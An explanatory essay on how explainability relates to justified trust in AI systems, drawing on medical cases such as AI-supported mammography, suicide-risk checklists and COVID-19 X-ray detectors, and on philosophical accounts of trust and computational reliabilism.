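# Explainability and Justified Trust in AI Systems, and Why Their Relation Differs Between Domains

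## What do explainability and trust mean?

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn how or why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an output. Trust is an attitude towards a system or an institution that disposes a person to rely on it. Trust is justified when the person has good grounds for it, such as test results, a track record or sound oversight. Explainability and justified trust can each occur without the other, and medicine has clear cases of both kinds, but researchers and policymakers often treat explainability as the way to justified trust.

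In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this standard with a procedure in which an AI system marked suspicious areas and sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's requirement that screening with AI not be appreciably worse.

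The system was Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a model that passes an image through many layers of numerical filters whose values it has learned from earlier images. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, Transpara gives radiologists a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination and marks suspicious regions. The marks show radiologists where to look, but not how the network computed the score from the pixels. Such a system is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its steps from input to output even with full access to it. Trust in the Swedish procedure is nevertheless well supported, although the trial tested radiologists and software together and so gives little evidence about the software working alone.

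The SAD PERSONS scale is the reverse case. It is a paper checklist that hospitals use with patients who have harmed themselves. It is not AI, but it has the same form as the simplest AI models. A clinician goes through ten items, such as depression or hopelessness, and adds up the points. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 moderate, and 7 to 10 high. Every step is visible. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* (Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues, 2018) applied the scale to 4,000 episodes of self-harm at English emergency departments and checked what happened in the following six months. On a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the scale scored 51% for predicting repeat self-harm. Of the 18 people who died by suicide, 12 (67%) had a low-risk score, about the same as the 70% among those who did not die.

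Steeg and colleagues had to reconstruct the scores from hospital records, and only 2% of cases had data on all ten items, so missing data may have made the scale look worse than it is. But they also cite a smaller study of 483 patients in which clinicians filled in the scales themselves, and the scales predicted repeat self-harm less well than the clinician's or the patient's own rating of the risk.

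A clinician can retrace how a SAD PERSONS score was calculated and still not know how often such scores are right, because that can only be learned by following up patients.

### Kinds of explanation

One way to make a system explainable is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short scorecard or a decision tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a scorecard for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. It adds 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more for one of at least 40, and it subtracts 6 if the patient is female. Anyone with more than 1 point should have a diagnostic test. Patients can work out the score in their heads. For example, a 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass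 index of 28 gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so she should be tested. Without the high blood pressure, she would have −2 points and would not need the test.

The alternative is to keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself generates to explain an output after the model has produced it. Three kinds are common.

- Feature attributions give each input a number for its contribution to one output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods, and for images the result is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map.
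- Counterfactuals name a change in the input that would have changed the output, for example a higher income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one.
- A language model's written reasoning is text that the model generates along with its answer, setting out steps or reasons for it.

All of these can explain very little. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly identical, so a viewer learns which part of the picture the network used but not how it used it. Post-hoc explanations can also lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the output. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

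Researchers use these terms differently. Atf and Lewis use "explainability" only for post-hoc explanations and call the built-in kind "interpretability", while the broader sense of explainability covers both. Rudin's "black box" is also broader than "opaque system", since it includes models that are merely secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its maker does not publish the formula. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but publishing a neural network's millions of parameters would not make the network understandable.

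### Trust and reliance

Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one's attitude to the system. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from Katherine Hawley. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) made the classic proposal for distinguishing trust from reliance, based on how people react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Someone whose friend gives away a secret, by contrast, can rightly feel betrayed. Baier argues that trust depends on the other person's goodwill, while reliance can rest on their habits, fear or self-interest. People can therefore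 rely on those they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers may have to keep buying food from the same shop.

Hawley bases trust on commitment, whereas Baier bases it on goodwill. In Hawley's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, a colleague always brings too much lunch, and someone who eats the leftovers only relies on the colleague. If the two plan to eat together and the colleague brings nothing, the other person has reason to complain because the colleague has broken a commitment.

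Software has no goodwill, and it is doubtful that it can make commitments, so some philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust, also in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows a sense in which people can trust AI. Predictive trust means relying on another party and believing that they will deliver, and affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to. A radiologist who says she trusts the screening software probably means the predictive kind.

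Trustworthiness, unlike trust, belongs to the trusted system or institution, and consists of the properties that make trust in it well placed. Trust and trustworthiness often don't match. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients' trust was misplaced but arguably justified, since patients seldom have reason to check a psychiatrist's degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is based on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone trustworthy. People can also distrust someone trustworthy, as when prejudice leads them to disbelieve a reliable witness.

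Evidence for trust is also specific to a task and its conditions. In *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis, Kearns (2022) describes lending a car to a friend who had earned his licence in a quiet suburb. The friend drove well there, but then went the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive, but only in the suburb.

Reliance on single outputs is often what matters in practice with AI. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. Explanations are one possible aid to appropriate reliance. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with analysts who watch computer networks for attacks, describes another, called probability calibration. This adjusts a model's stated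 confidence so that, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases it marks as 80% certain. An analyst can use that confidence figure without knowing how the model works.

Rudin and colleagues argue strongly for interpretable models, but they write that such models permit "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and the decision may well be to distrust the model.

### Four combinations

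Crossing explainability with justified trust gives four combinations, and hospitals have seen all of them.

| | Trust justified | Trust not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainable** | 2HELPS2B, a six-item score for seizure risk in intensive care | SAD PERSONS, a ten-item checklist for suicide risk |
| **Opaque** | Transpara, as radiologists used it in the Swedish trial | Neural networks from 2020 for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays |

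2HELPS2B shows that a simple scorecard can predict seizure risk. Researchers built it with a machine-learning method that searches for the most accurate scorecard with small whole-number points. It combines a patient's seizure history with five patterns in a recording of brain activity to give a score from 0 to 7. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested it on recordings from a Taiwanese hospital. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings that scored 1 and all five that scored 4 or more. Five recordings are weak evidence, but several earlier studies had already validated the score on longer recordings.

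The COVID-19 detectors looked accurate when their developers tested them. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that they failed in new hospitals, and uses explanation methods to show that they relied on incidental differences between the sets of images rather than on signs of disease. The paper also warns that testing a model on outside data is not always enough to expose such shortcuts. In the Swedish case, a large randomised trial in working clinics is much stronger evidence than a test on collected images, but it is still evidence about Swedish women and the equipment in those clinics.

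So a tool's column in the table depends on how it is used. SAD PERSONS is in the right-hand column as a predictor of self-harm and suicide, but it might be harmless as a reminder of topics to raise with a patient.

### Who does the trusting

"Do people trust it?" is too vague a question to ask about an AI system, because several parties may have to. In breast screening they are:

- the operator, who runs the system and can switch it off, in this case the screening programme;
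- the professional user, who works with the outputs, in this case the radiologist;
- the affected person, about whom someone makes a decision and who may never use the system, in this case the woman who comes for screening;
- the public, who pay for the programme and decide whether to turn up;
- the regulator, who decides whether the manufacturer may sell the product.

People who rely on an AI system do not all trust the same thing. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that patients need to trust their physicians to interpret AI outputs responsibly, while physicians need to trust the tools. On that view, patients mainly trust their physicians, and trust the software only through their physicians' judgement.

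Radiologists, patients and regulators also need different explanations. A mark on a mammogram helps a radiologist, who can look at the spot and form her own opinion. The woman being screened probably cannot read the image. She is more likely to ask why an algorithm put her in a high-risk group and recommended a further scan, which is the question *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* raises. A regulator learns almost nothing from a single mark and needs error rates over many thousands of examinations. The sleep apnoea scorecard is most useful to the patient, who can see immediately that her blood pressure pushed her total over the threshold, but the regulator still cannot tell how many cases of apnoea the card misses.

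### Where the claim came from

The claim that explanations build trust took its current form in 2016, when Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They argued that people will not use a model they do not trust, and that seeing the reasons for individual predictions helps them decide whether to trust it. The same year, the American military research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI, which ran until 2021 and aimed at systems that users could understand and appropriately trust. Its announcement included a chart in which the more accurate methods were less explainable. Rudin objected that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission made "explicability" one of four ethical principles in its guidelines for trustworthy AI and called it crucial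 for users' trust.

Ribeiro's paper and DARPA's programme both aimed to help people trust the right systems, rather than to increase trust in general. Later work has tended to overlook this distinction. Atf and Lewis observe that much of the literature assumes that explainability fosters trust, and they count this assumption among the main reasons the field grew. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) still names trustworthiness as the primary objective of explainability. By contrast, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the idea that explanations guide users to the right level of trust among the field's false assumptions.

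The claim has some basis, since people seem to have a reason to trust a system if they can see how it decides and it decides as they think a sensible decision-maker would. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, restate this as two conditions from earlier work: the user understands the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning matches the user's prior idea of what is reasonable. SAD PERSONS plausibly meets both conditions, yet it predicted no better than chance. A clinician can understand all of it in a minute, and items such as depression and stated intent are what most clinicians would expect to matter.

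## Must an AI system be explainable before trust in it is justified?

SAD PERSONS shows that explainability alone cannot justify trust. Philosophers disagree about whether trust can be justified without it. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that it can:

1. Some notions of trust plausibly require explainability.
2. Those notions do not suit AI.
3. The notions of trust that do suit AI do not require explainability.
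4. So explainability is not necessary for the trust in AI that matters.

In the ABC radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron distinguishes strong from moderate notions of trust. Strong trust includes an expectation about the other party's motives, such as goodwill or moral commitment, which are the extra factors Baier and Hawley proposed. He gives two examples of moderate trust. One is an unquestioning attitude, in which a person relies on something and stops asking whether they should, as a climber does with a rope. The other is discretionary authority, in which a person hands over decisions that would normally be their own, as when giving a lawyer power of attorney. Someone who gives an AI system this authority predicts it will work and thinks it ought to, because its makers said it would.

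Baron supports premise 1 with the case of a cat-sitter. If trusting a friend to look after the cat means expecting the friend to act out of goodwill, then the trust is reasonable only if the owner has some idea why the friend acts. That is plausible, but it demands much less than AI researchers usually have in mind. People learn their friends' motives from years of conversation and behaviour, without tracing the steps in their friends' brains. Baron could give up premise 1 and keep his conclusion, which depends mainly on premises 2 and 3 and is compatible with a notion of trust that never required explainability.

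### Can people trust AI at all?

Baron's reason for premise 2 is that present AI systems do not have minds capable of goodwill or moral belief. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) goes further and argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan was criticising the European Commission's expert group, which wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it.

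Ryan lists five components of trust. The trusting person is confident the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, is vulnerable if the other fails, may feel betrayed in that case, and believes the other has the right kind of motive. AI can meet the first three but not the last two, because software does not care about anyone and cannot take responsibility.

Some philosophers drop the last two components, which leaves roughly Faulkner's predictive trust. Ryan answers with a case from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will behave, so they can rely on him, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. Ryan concludes that prediction without regard to motive is just reliance. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies shift the blame for harm onto their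 products.

Of the replies that Durán and Pozzi survey, the one by Georg Starke and colleagues gives AI the most credit and is the weakest. They argue that AI has a minimal kind of agency, like that of the Berlin key, which helps to keep a building shut because its owner cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door. But nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary, and Ryan's objection is that AI lacks responsibility.

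Philip Nickel, who introduced the idea of discretionary authority, gives a better reply. He accepts that software has no obligations, but argues that a physician who lets a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery is entitled to expect it to work properly, and that its developers are obliged to make sure it does. Margit Sutrop concludes more simply that people who say they trust AI really trust its makers. She thereby concedes most of Ryan's case, since he never denied that people can trust companies and engineers. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues instead define a simple form of trust as reliance without monitoring.

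Outside philosophy, the weaker sense of trust seems to be prevailing. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that an expert panel agreed on a minimal definition close to Nickel's, on which trusting medical AI means giving it discretionary power over a specific task. Reserving the word for people also has a drawback. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that if only agents can be trusted, it becomes harder to say that anyone distrusts a machine, and people may badly need to express that distrust.

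The outcome of this argument matters little for explainability. If Ryan is right, the question becomes whether people can be justified in relying on an opaque system, and Baron's case for premise 3 already starts from reliance. Strong trust would, however, be directed at the people who build and use a system, since patients and citizens can expect goodwill from them. By premise 1, patients and citizens would then need to know why those people act as they do, which Baron accepts. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, similarly concludes that the aim should be to make the whole social and technical setting worthy of trust, rather than just the software. People can demand a company's reasons for releasing a program even if nobody can understand how the program works.

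### Trust based on a track record

Premise 3 is the most contested. Baron asks his listeners to imagine finding an alien device that suggests recipes. Nobody can explain it, even in principle, but it keeps suggesting recipes that its owner likes. After enough good meals, it seems reasonable to rely on the device and to stop questioning it. People do the same with most of their technology and, as Alex John London has argued, doctors do it with some drugs. Baron grants that an explanation would make reliance easier, but he claims only that reliance can be justified without one.

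A bad recipe ruins only one dinner for the owner, so this example is easier than most real ones. When the stakes are higher, the record has to be longer and better. Where failures are rare and deadly, as with self-driving cars, it is hard to say how many test miles would be enough. Higher stakes therefore require more evidence about performance, but they do not by themselves make an explanation necessary.

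In *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), Ning Fan replies that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), and argues that the case for trusting unexplainable systems on "a sound inductive basis" is stronger than Fan allows.

Fan's title is about trustworthiness, while Baron's argument is about when trust is appropriate, and one can be present without the other, as happened with Alemi's patients. An opaque system with an excellent record might be another such case. This is a real worry only if something is wrong with the system that its record does not reveal. There are at least two ways this could happen. The record may come from conditions that no longer hold, or the system may have reached its correct answers in an unacceptable way. Both are hard cases for computational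 reliabilism, the most developed account of what makes an inductive basis sound.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view, due to Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good eyesight justifies people in believing there is a chair in front of them, even if they know nothing about the retina. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They start from the fact that nobody can survey all the steps by which a large computation supports its result. If justification required this, nobody would be justified in believing the result.

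Their alternative is to look for evidence outside the algorithm. Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) gives a working definition with two parts. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and people have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of diverse "reliability indicators". Durán and Pozzi sort these indicators into three groups:

- Technical performance covers error rates, robustness, the quality of the data, and whether the tests suit the purpose of the system.
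- Scientific practice covers how well the system and its data build on established theories and findings.
- Scientific debate covers what happens when other researchers examine, dispute and try to replicate the results, and when regulators test them.

Their example is a system from the company BenevolentAI, which searches the medical literature for new uses of drugs and identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues then warned that the drug was associated with more herpes infections in some patients, and BenevolentAI's team became more cautious about recommending it for them. The dispute gave doctors better reason to believe a narrower claim about the drug, even though nobody had examined the software's inner workings.

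Durán and Pozzi also argue that explanation is a weaker basis for trust than it seems. If researchers use a second program to explain an opaque one, they need a reason to think the second program describes the first correctly. They could check it with a third program, but the same doubt applies to that one. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanation as the only ground for trust, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Reliabilism faces a similar regress, because the indicators have to be reliable too, but observation can end that regress, as when someone eventually finds out whether a patient had cancer.

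The weakest part of the theory is the phrase "most of the time". If one woman in a hundred has breast cancer, a program that declares every woman healthy is right 99% of the time and useless. The indicators should rule out such a program, since any competent test would count missed cancers separately, but then the judgment that a system is reliable depends mostly on the indicators and very little on the definition. Durán and Pozzi raise a related problem. An oncology system that is usually right may tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy, and the system still counts as reliable under the theory. They leave open whether physicians may go on relying on it. Durán and Karin Jongsma brought the theory to medicine in 2021. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they hold that AI cannot and should not replace physicians, so there should at least be someone who might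 catch the error.

No one knows how many indicators are enough, either. When only a few are available, they can have too much influence on the verdict, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the "tyranny of the few".

### When the population changes

Baron told ABC that people can measure from the outside whether a system works equally well for different populations, by comparing its diagnoses with the facts in America, Australia and Europe.

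When a network is used on a group where a disease is more or less common, people can work out how reliable its alarms will be without testing it again or looking inside it. Suppose a network catches 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 95% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients produce 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two in three alarms are correct. If a health service uses the network with the same accuracy rates on the general population, where 1% have the disease, 1,000 people produce 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms are correct.

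Failures are much harder to foresee when the signs a network uses stop correlating with the disease. This happened when the COVID-19 detectors reached new hospitals, and nothing in their earlier record indicated that it would. A reliabilist would say that the record justified beliefs only about the old hospitals and that someone should have retested the detectors. That is correct, but someone must first suspect that the change matters, and then wait for the results.

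Explanations help people notice when a system might fail on a new population. A doctor who takes the sleep apnoea scorecard to a country where people develop the disorder at a lower body weight can see that its thresholds may be wrong. With an opaque network, she would have to test every difference between the two countries that she could think of. Explanations are therefore more valuable when the population changes, but it still takes a test on the new population to justify trust.

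### Right for the wrong reason

In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using features such as the curvature of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. They reported an accuracy of about 95%. *Beyond transparency* uses this classifier to argue against the view that explanations justify trust in AI systems. On that view, someone who can see how the network classified a suspect as a criminal has a justification for believing that the suspect is one. Under computational reliabilism, the algorithm would instead count as unreliable.

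That conclusion is a little hasty, because advocates of explanation can reply that people need to see the reason in order to reject it. Reliabilists also seem undecided about the case, since Durán and Pozzi write that the classifier can be called reliable because it is accurate, but that no judge should trust it. The best way to reconcile these verdicts is to treat accuracy as only one indicator of reliability. No established theory connects mouth shape with crime, and the classifier would not survive scientific debate.

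In this case, however, the bad reason is visible from the outside, because everyone knows that the network's only input is faces. The COVID-19 detectors took chest X-rays, the same images a doctor would examine, and the bad reason was hidden in how the detectors used them. If the incidental differences they relied on had been present in every hospital that tested them, they would have scored well on every measure of technical performance.

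Explanation methods can sometimes find such reasons. Durán and Pozzi describe one by Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick, which changes the inputs to a model and measures how much its outputs change. In their example, a model classifies a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he has $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. He might suspect that his origin counted against him, but the method attributes the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education. A reliabilist could accept this method as one more test, since it works by varying inputs and observing outputs, so the two camps are closer in practice than in theory.

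They still disagree about whether such a test is ever required. If a bad reason matters only because it may lead to errors later, then wide enough testing for errors could in principle replace a test of reasons. But a judge who sentenced someone for the curve of their nose would wrong that person even if such predictions were always correct. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it, and says that it serves the warranted trust of people who receive decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) also denies that accuracy is enough. Premise 3 therefore looks strong where a person only wants a correct answer, but weak where they are also entitled to an acceptable reason.

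### Opaque AI in science

Science is a useful test of reliabilism because scientists want correct answers, yet some philosophers think a good record is not enough to justify scientists' trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the fact that scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do. They have to trust each other to be honest and careful, and this trust is moral, since a colleague who fakes data betrays them. Instruments fit into this arrangement because someone understands them. A biologist who does not know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it.

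Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks the chain of trust between colleagues. Even the developers of a neural network cannot follow its steps, so nobody can take informed responsibility for how it classifies the data. Classification involves value judgements, for example about which risks are worth taking, and colleagues need to trust that those judgements were acceptable. Koskinen also describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small round patch that anyone can print. To people it looks like a jumble of colours, but when it appears in a photograph, image classifiers label the picture a toaster, whatever else is in it.

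She grants that *Grounds for trust* describes well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that it justifies only reliance and gives scientists nobody to trust. Another solution would be to treat the researcher and the machine as a single extended agent, for which the researcher is responsible. But then the researcher must either monitor processes that nobody can follow or take responsibility for them blindly.

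Peters objected in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024) and, after Koskinen responded, replied in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). Peters's main argument is that human minds are opaque too. For example, a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, points to the plaques in one region, and mentions her training and record of accurate diagnoses. Other scientists accept this justification, though neither she nor they can be sure what went on in her brain or whether something irrelevant influenced her. If opacity ruled out trust, scientists could not trust one another.

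Peters thinks that developers can offer something similar. They can highlight the features that a model used, hide those features to see whether its performance drops, compare several explanation methods, and retrain the model if it depends on something it shouldn't. Peters also thinks that Koskinen's view seems to let developers disown a model's mistakes by pointing out that it is opaque. Koskinen answers that developers remain morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools they do not understand, but lack the informed responsibility that colleagues need from each other. Peters replies that developers choose the training data, the tests and the constraints, and so have informed responsibility for the quality of the results as well.

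We trust people without complete access to their minds, so justified trust in an AI system cannot require complete access to its inner workings. But this comparison does not show that a highlighted image can justify trust as well as a radiologist can. Colleagues can ask her follow-up questions, and they know from their own experience what kinds of mistakes radiologists make. Experience with people would not have led anyone to expect an AI system to make the toaster error.

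Peters also goes beyond pure reliabilism. For scientists to trust developers, Peters requires post-hoc explanations that are understandable and sufficiently faithful, as well as models that are accurate, validated by experts, designed with scientists' help, and monitored. So Peters and Koskinen both want some explanation in science, but disagree about how complete it must be. Peters suggests that trust comes in degrees, in which case scientists could trust a partly explained system somewhat less than a colleague.

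### When there is no time to explain

All of this assumes that people who want explanations can get them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which explanation can fail even when the explainer and the listener are honest, rational and motivated, communicate perfectly, and share some knowledge. It can fail because they don't know where their knowledge overlaps.

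In the model, the explainer knows N concepts, and the listener knows K of them. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a shared one and lead the listener from it to the new one. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer explaining to a doctor a diagnostic program that combines many decision trees. The engineer could start from the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions, but may fail to think of it during a short consultation and begin with the mathematics instead.

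The explainer tries one concept at a time. In the easiest case, where every concept is connected to every other, the expected number of tries is

N / (K + 1).

An explainer who knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener needs about 27 tries to find a shared one. If the explainer knows 3,000 concepts and shares only 10, it takes about 273. Greater expertise therefore makes explanation slower, unless the shared knowledge grows with it.

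The parties also have to decide when to give up. Each failed try is evidence that they share less than they hoped. Suppose they start by treating every amount of overlap as equally likely. The first try then has a 1/2 chance of success, and if each try fails, the chance falls to 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and 1/5 on the fourth. If a successful explanation gains them 100 points and each try loses them 22, the expected gains from the four tries, before subtracting the 22, are 50, 33, 25 and 20. They should therefore stop after three failures, because the fourth try would lose more than it is expected to gain. They might still have shared 30 concepts and been unlucky. Parties who start with a confident estimate of the overlap keep trying for longer, because each failure changes their estimate less.

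Truong and colleagues conclude that the listener must then either reject a possibly valuable output or accept it on trust, so trust sometimes has to come before explanation. The model supports this conclusion but does not show that the trust would be justified, because a failed explanation is no reason to believe the output. To justify trust, Truong and colleagues recommend that AI systems build up a verifiable track record in each field, as calculators have done, which is Baron's inductive basis. They also regard trust as an inferior substitute for understanding, since people who accept a result without understanding it cannot easily adapt it or teach it to others. They warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, after which people may stop asking for real ones.

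Some of the model's assumptions make explanation look harder than it is. Real explainers can guess much of what a doctor knows, whereas the explainer in the model searches almost blindly. Other assumptions make explanation look easier, such as the assumption that the listener will accept any chain of concepts, however long. The time limit varies widely from person to person. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient may have to trust the software before getting an explanation, but the hospital that bought it had months to ask questions.

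## Does an explanation support trust or replace it with checking?

Suppose the doctor with ten minutes for a patient does have time to read an explanation of the software's output. If she reads it to find out whether the output is right, she is checking the software, and people mostly check what they do not fully trust. Whether explanations support trust therefore depends on what trust is and what ought to cause it.

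### Trust caused by trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines warranted trust by its cause. On this account, people trust an AI system to keep a particular "contract", such as diagnosing accurately or not discriminating by race, when they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that making the system better or worse would, at least in theory, change the trust.

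For example, a company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good-looking interface, so attractive programs tend to be more accurate. Someone who trusts a program because it looks good may well be trusting an accurate one. But if the company secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the program as much as before. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program never fails.

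This suggests an experiment. Researchers measure people's trust in a system, then make the system worse, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

"Warranted" has a narrower meaning here than in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses it to cover justified, well-grounded and plausible trust. Trust can also pass the experiment and still be too high. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), point out that a causal link does not determine how much trust is right. Suppose a program's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and a doctor's estimate of it falls from 99% to 89%. Her trust follows the change exactly, but it is nine points too high both times.

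Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as shown by tests, its record in use or an expert's opinion. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the system reasons and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning, two conditions that Bigdeli et al. restate. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust, which not everyone can reach. A layperson may follow a small decision tree for a specialised medical question and still have no idea whether it is sensible. Jacovi and colleagues also count it as a success when an explanation leads users to distrust a bad system.

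Their most interesting example is a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, with equal numbers of each, so that it is right half the time overall. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a doctor can accept the model's answers for younger patients and ignore the rest. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the explanation has made the model more trustworthy. Ferrario and Loi object that the model is exactly as accurate as before, and that only the doctor's use of it has improved. They then ask whether the trust at issue is the doctor's trust in the model or other people's trust in the doctor who uses it.

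### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi belong to a tradition that contrasts trust with control. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that tighter controls on institutions can endanger the public trust they are meant to restore, because control expresses a lack of trust. Monitoring an AI system, in this sense, means anything a user does to check whether it has done its job, such as comparing its diagnosis with their own or asking a colleague.

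What Ferrario and Loi call paradigmatic trust combines a belief that the system is trustworthy with reliance that involves little or no monitoring. They hold that explainability fosters trust in AI if and only if it does two things:

- it helps to justify, and to cause, the user's belief that the system is trustworthy;
- because of that belief, the user monitors the system less than they would without explanations.

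Belief and monitoring can vary separately, which gives four kinds of physician.

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy** | The trained physician | The careful physician |
| **Has no such belief** | The naive enthusiast | The sceptic |

The trained physician has used the system many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers. The careful physician thinks the system does what it promises, as long as someone skilled catches its obvious errors. The enthusiast has heard colleagues praise the system or likes its interface. The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used the system. Only the trained physician has paradigmatic trust that is both justified and warranted.

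Whether paradigmatic trust is warranted also depends on why a person monitors a system so little. A physician may have read about a system's excellent test results but work in a hospital that gives her no say in whether to check its outputs. If she wishes she could check them, her trust is not warranted, because her belief in the system is not why she monitors it so little.

### Why reading an explanation counts as monitoring

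Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can meet their two conditions when the user is the one who trusts. In the clinic, a physician reads an explanation to decide whether to accept an output. This is monitoring, so the more she uses explanations, the less she trusts the system. Explanations might still lead some physicians to check less, but Ferrario and Loi argue that this would be unjustified, because understanding an output better does not show that the system is reliable.

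Engineers can also use explanations to find and fix faults before a system reaches the clinic. But the physician's reason to trust the repaired system is that it passes its tests, and that reason would be just as good if the engineers had found the fault some other way. Ferrario and Loi add that nobody should consider an explainable model more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

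The argument works best for explanations of single outputs. An explanation of a whole model can reduce monitoring, because it shows users which results to check. After reading the sleep apnoea scorecard once, a doctor knows that it uses only age, sex, blood pressure and weight. If tests show that it is generally accurate, she can accept most of its results and look more closely at patients for whom something else seems important. With the test results alone, she would not know which patients those were. Ferrario and Loi's trained physician also seems to have benefited from an explanation, since talking to engineers about a system's internal logic is one way to get one. Ferrario and Loi could reply that knowing the error patterns was enough.

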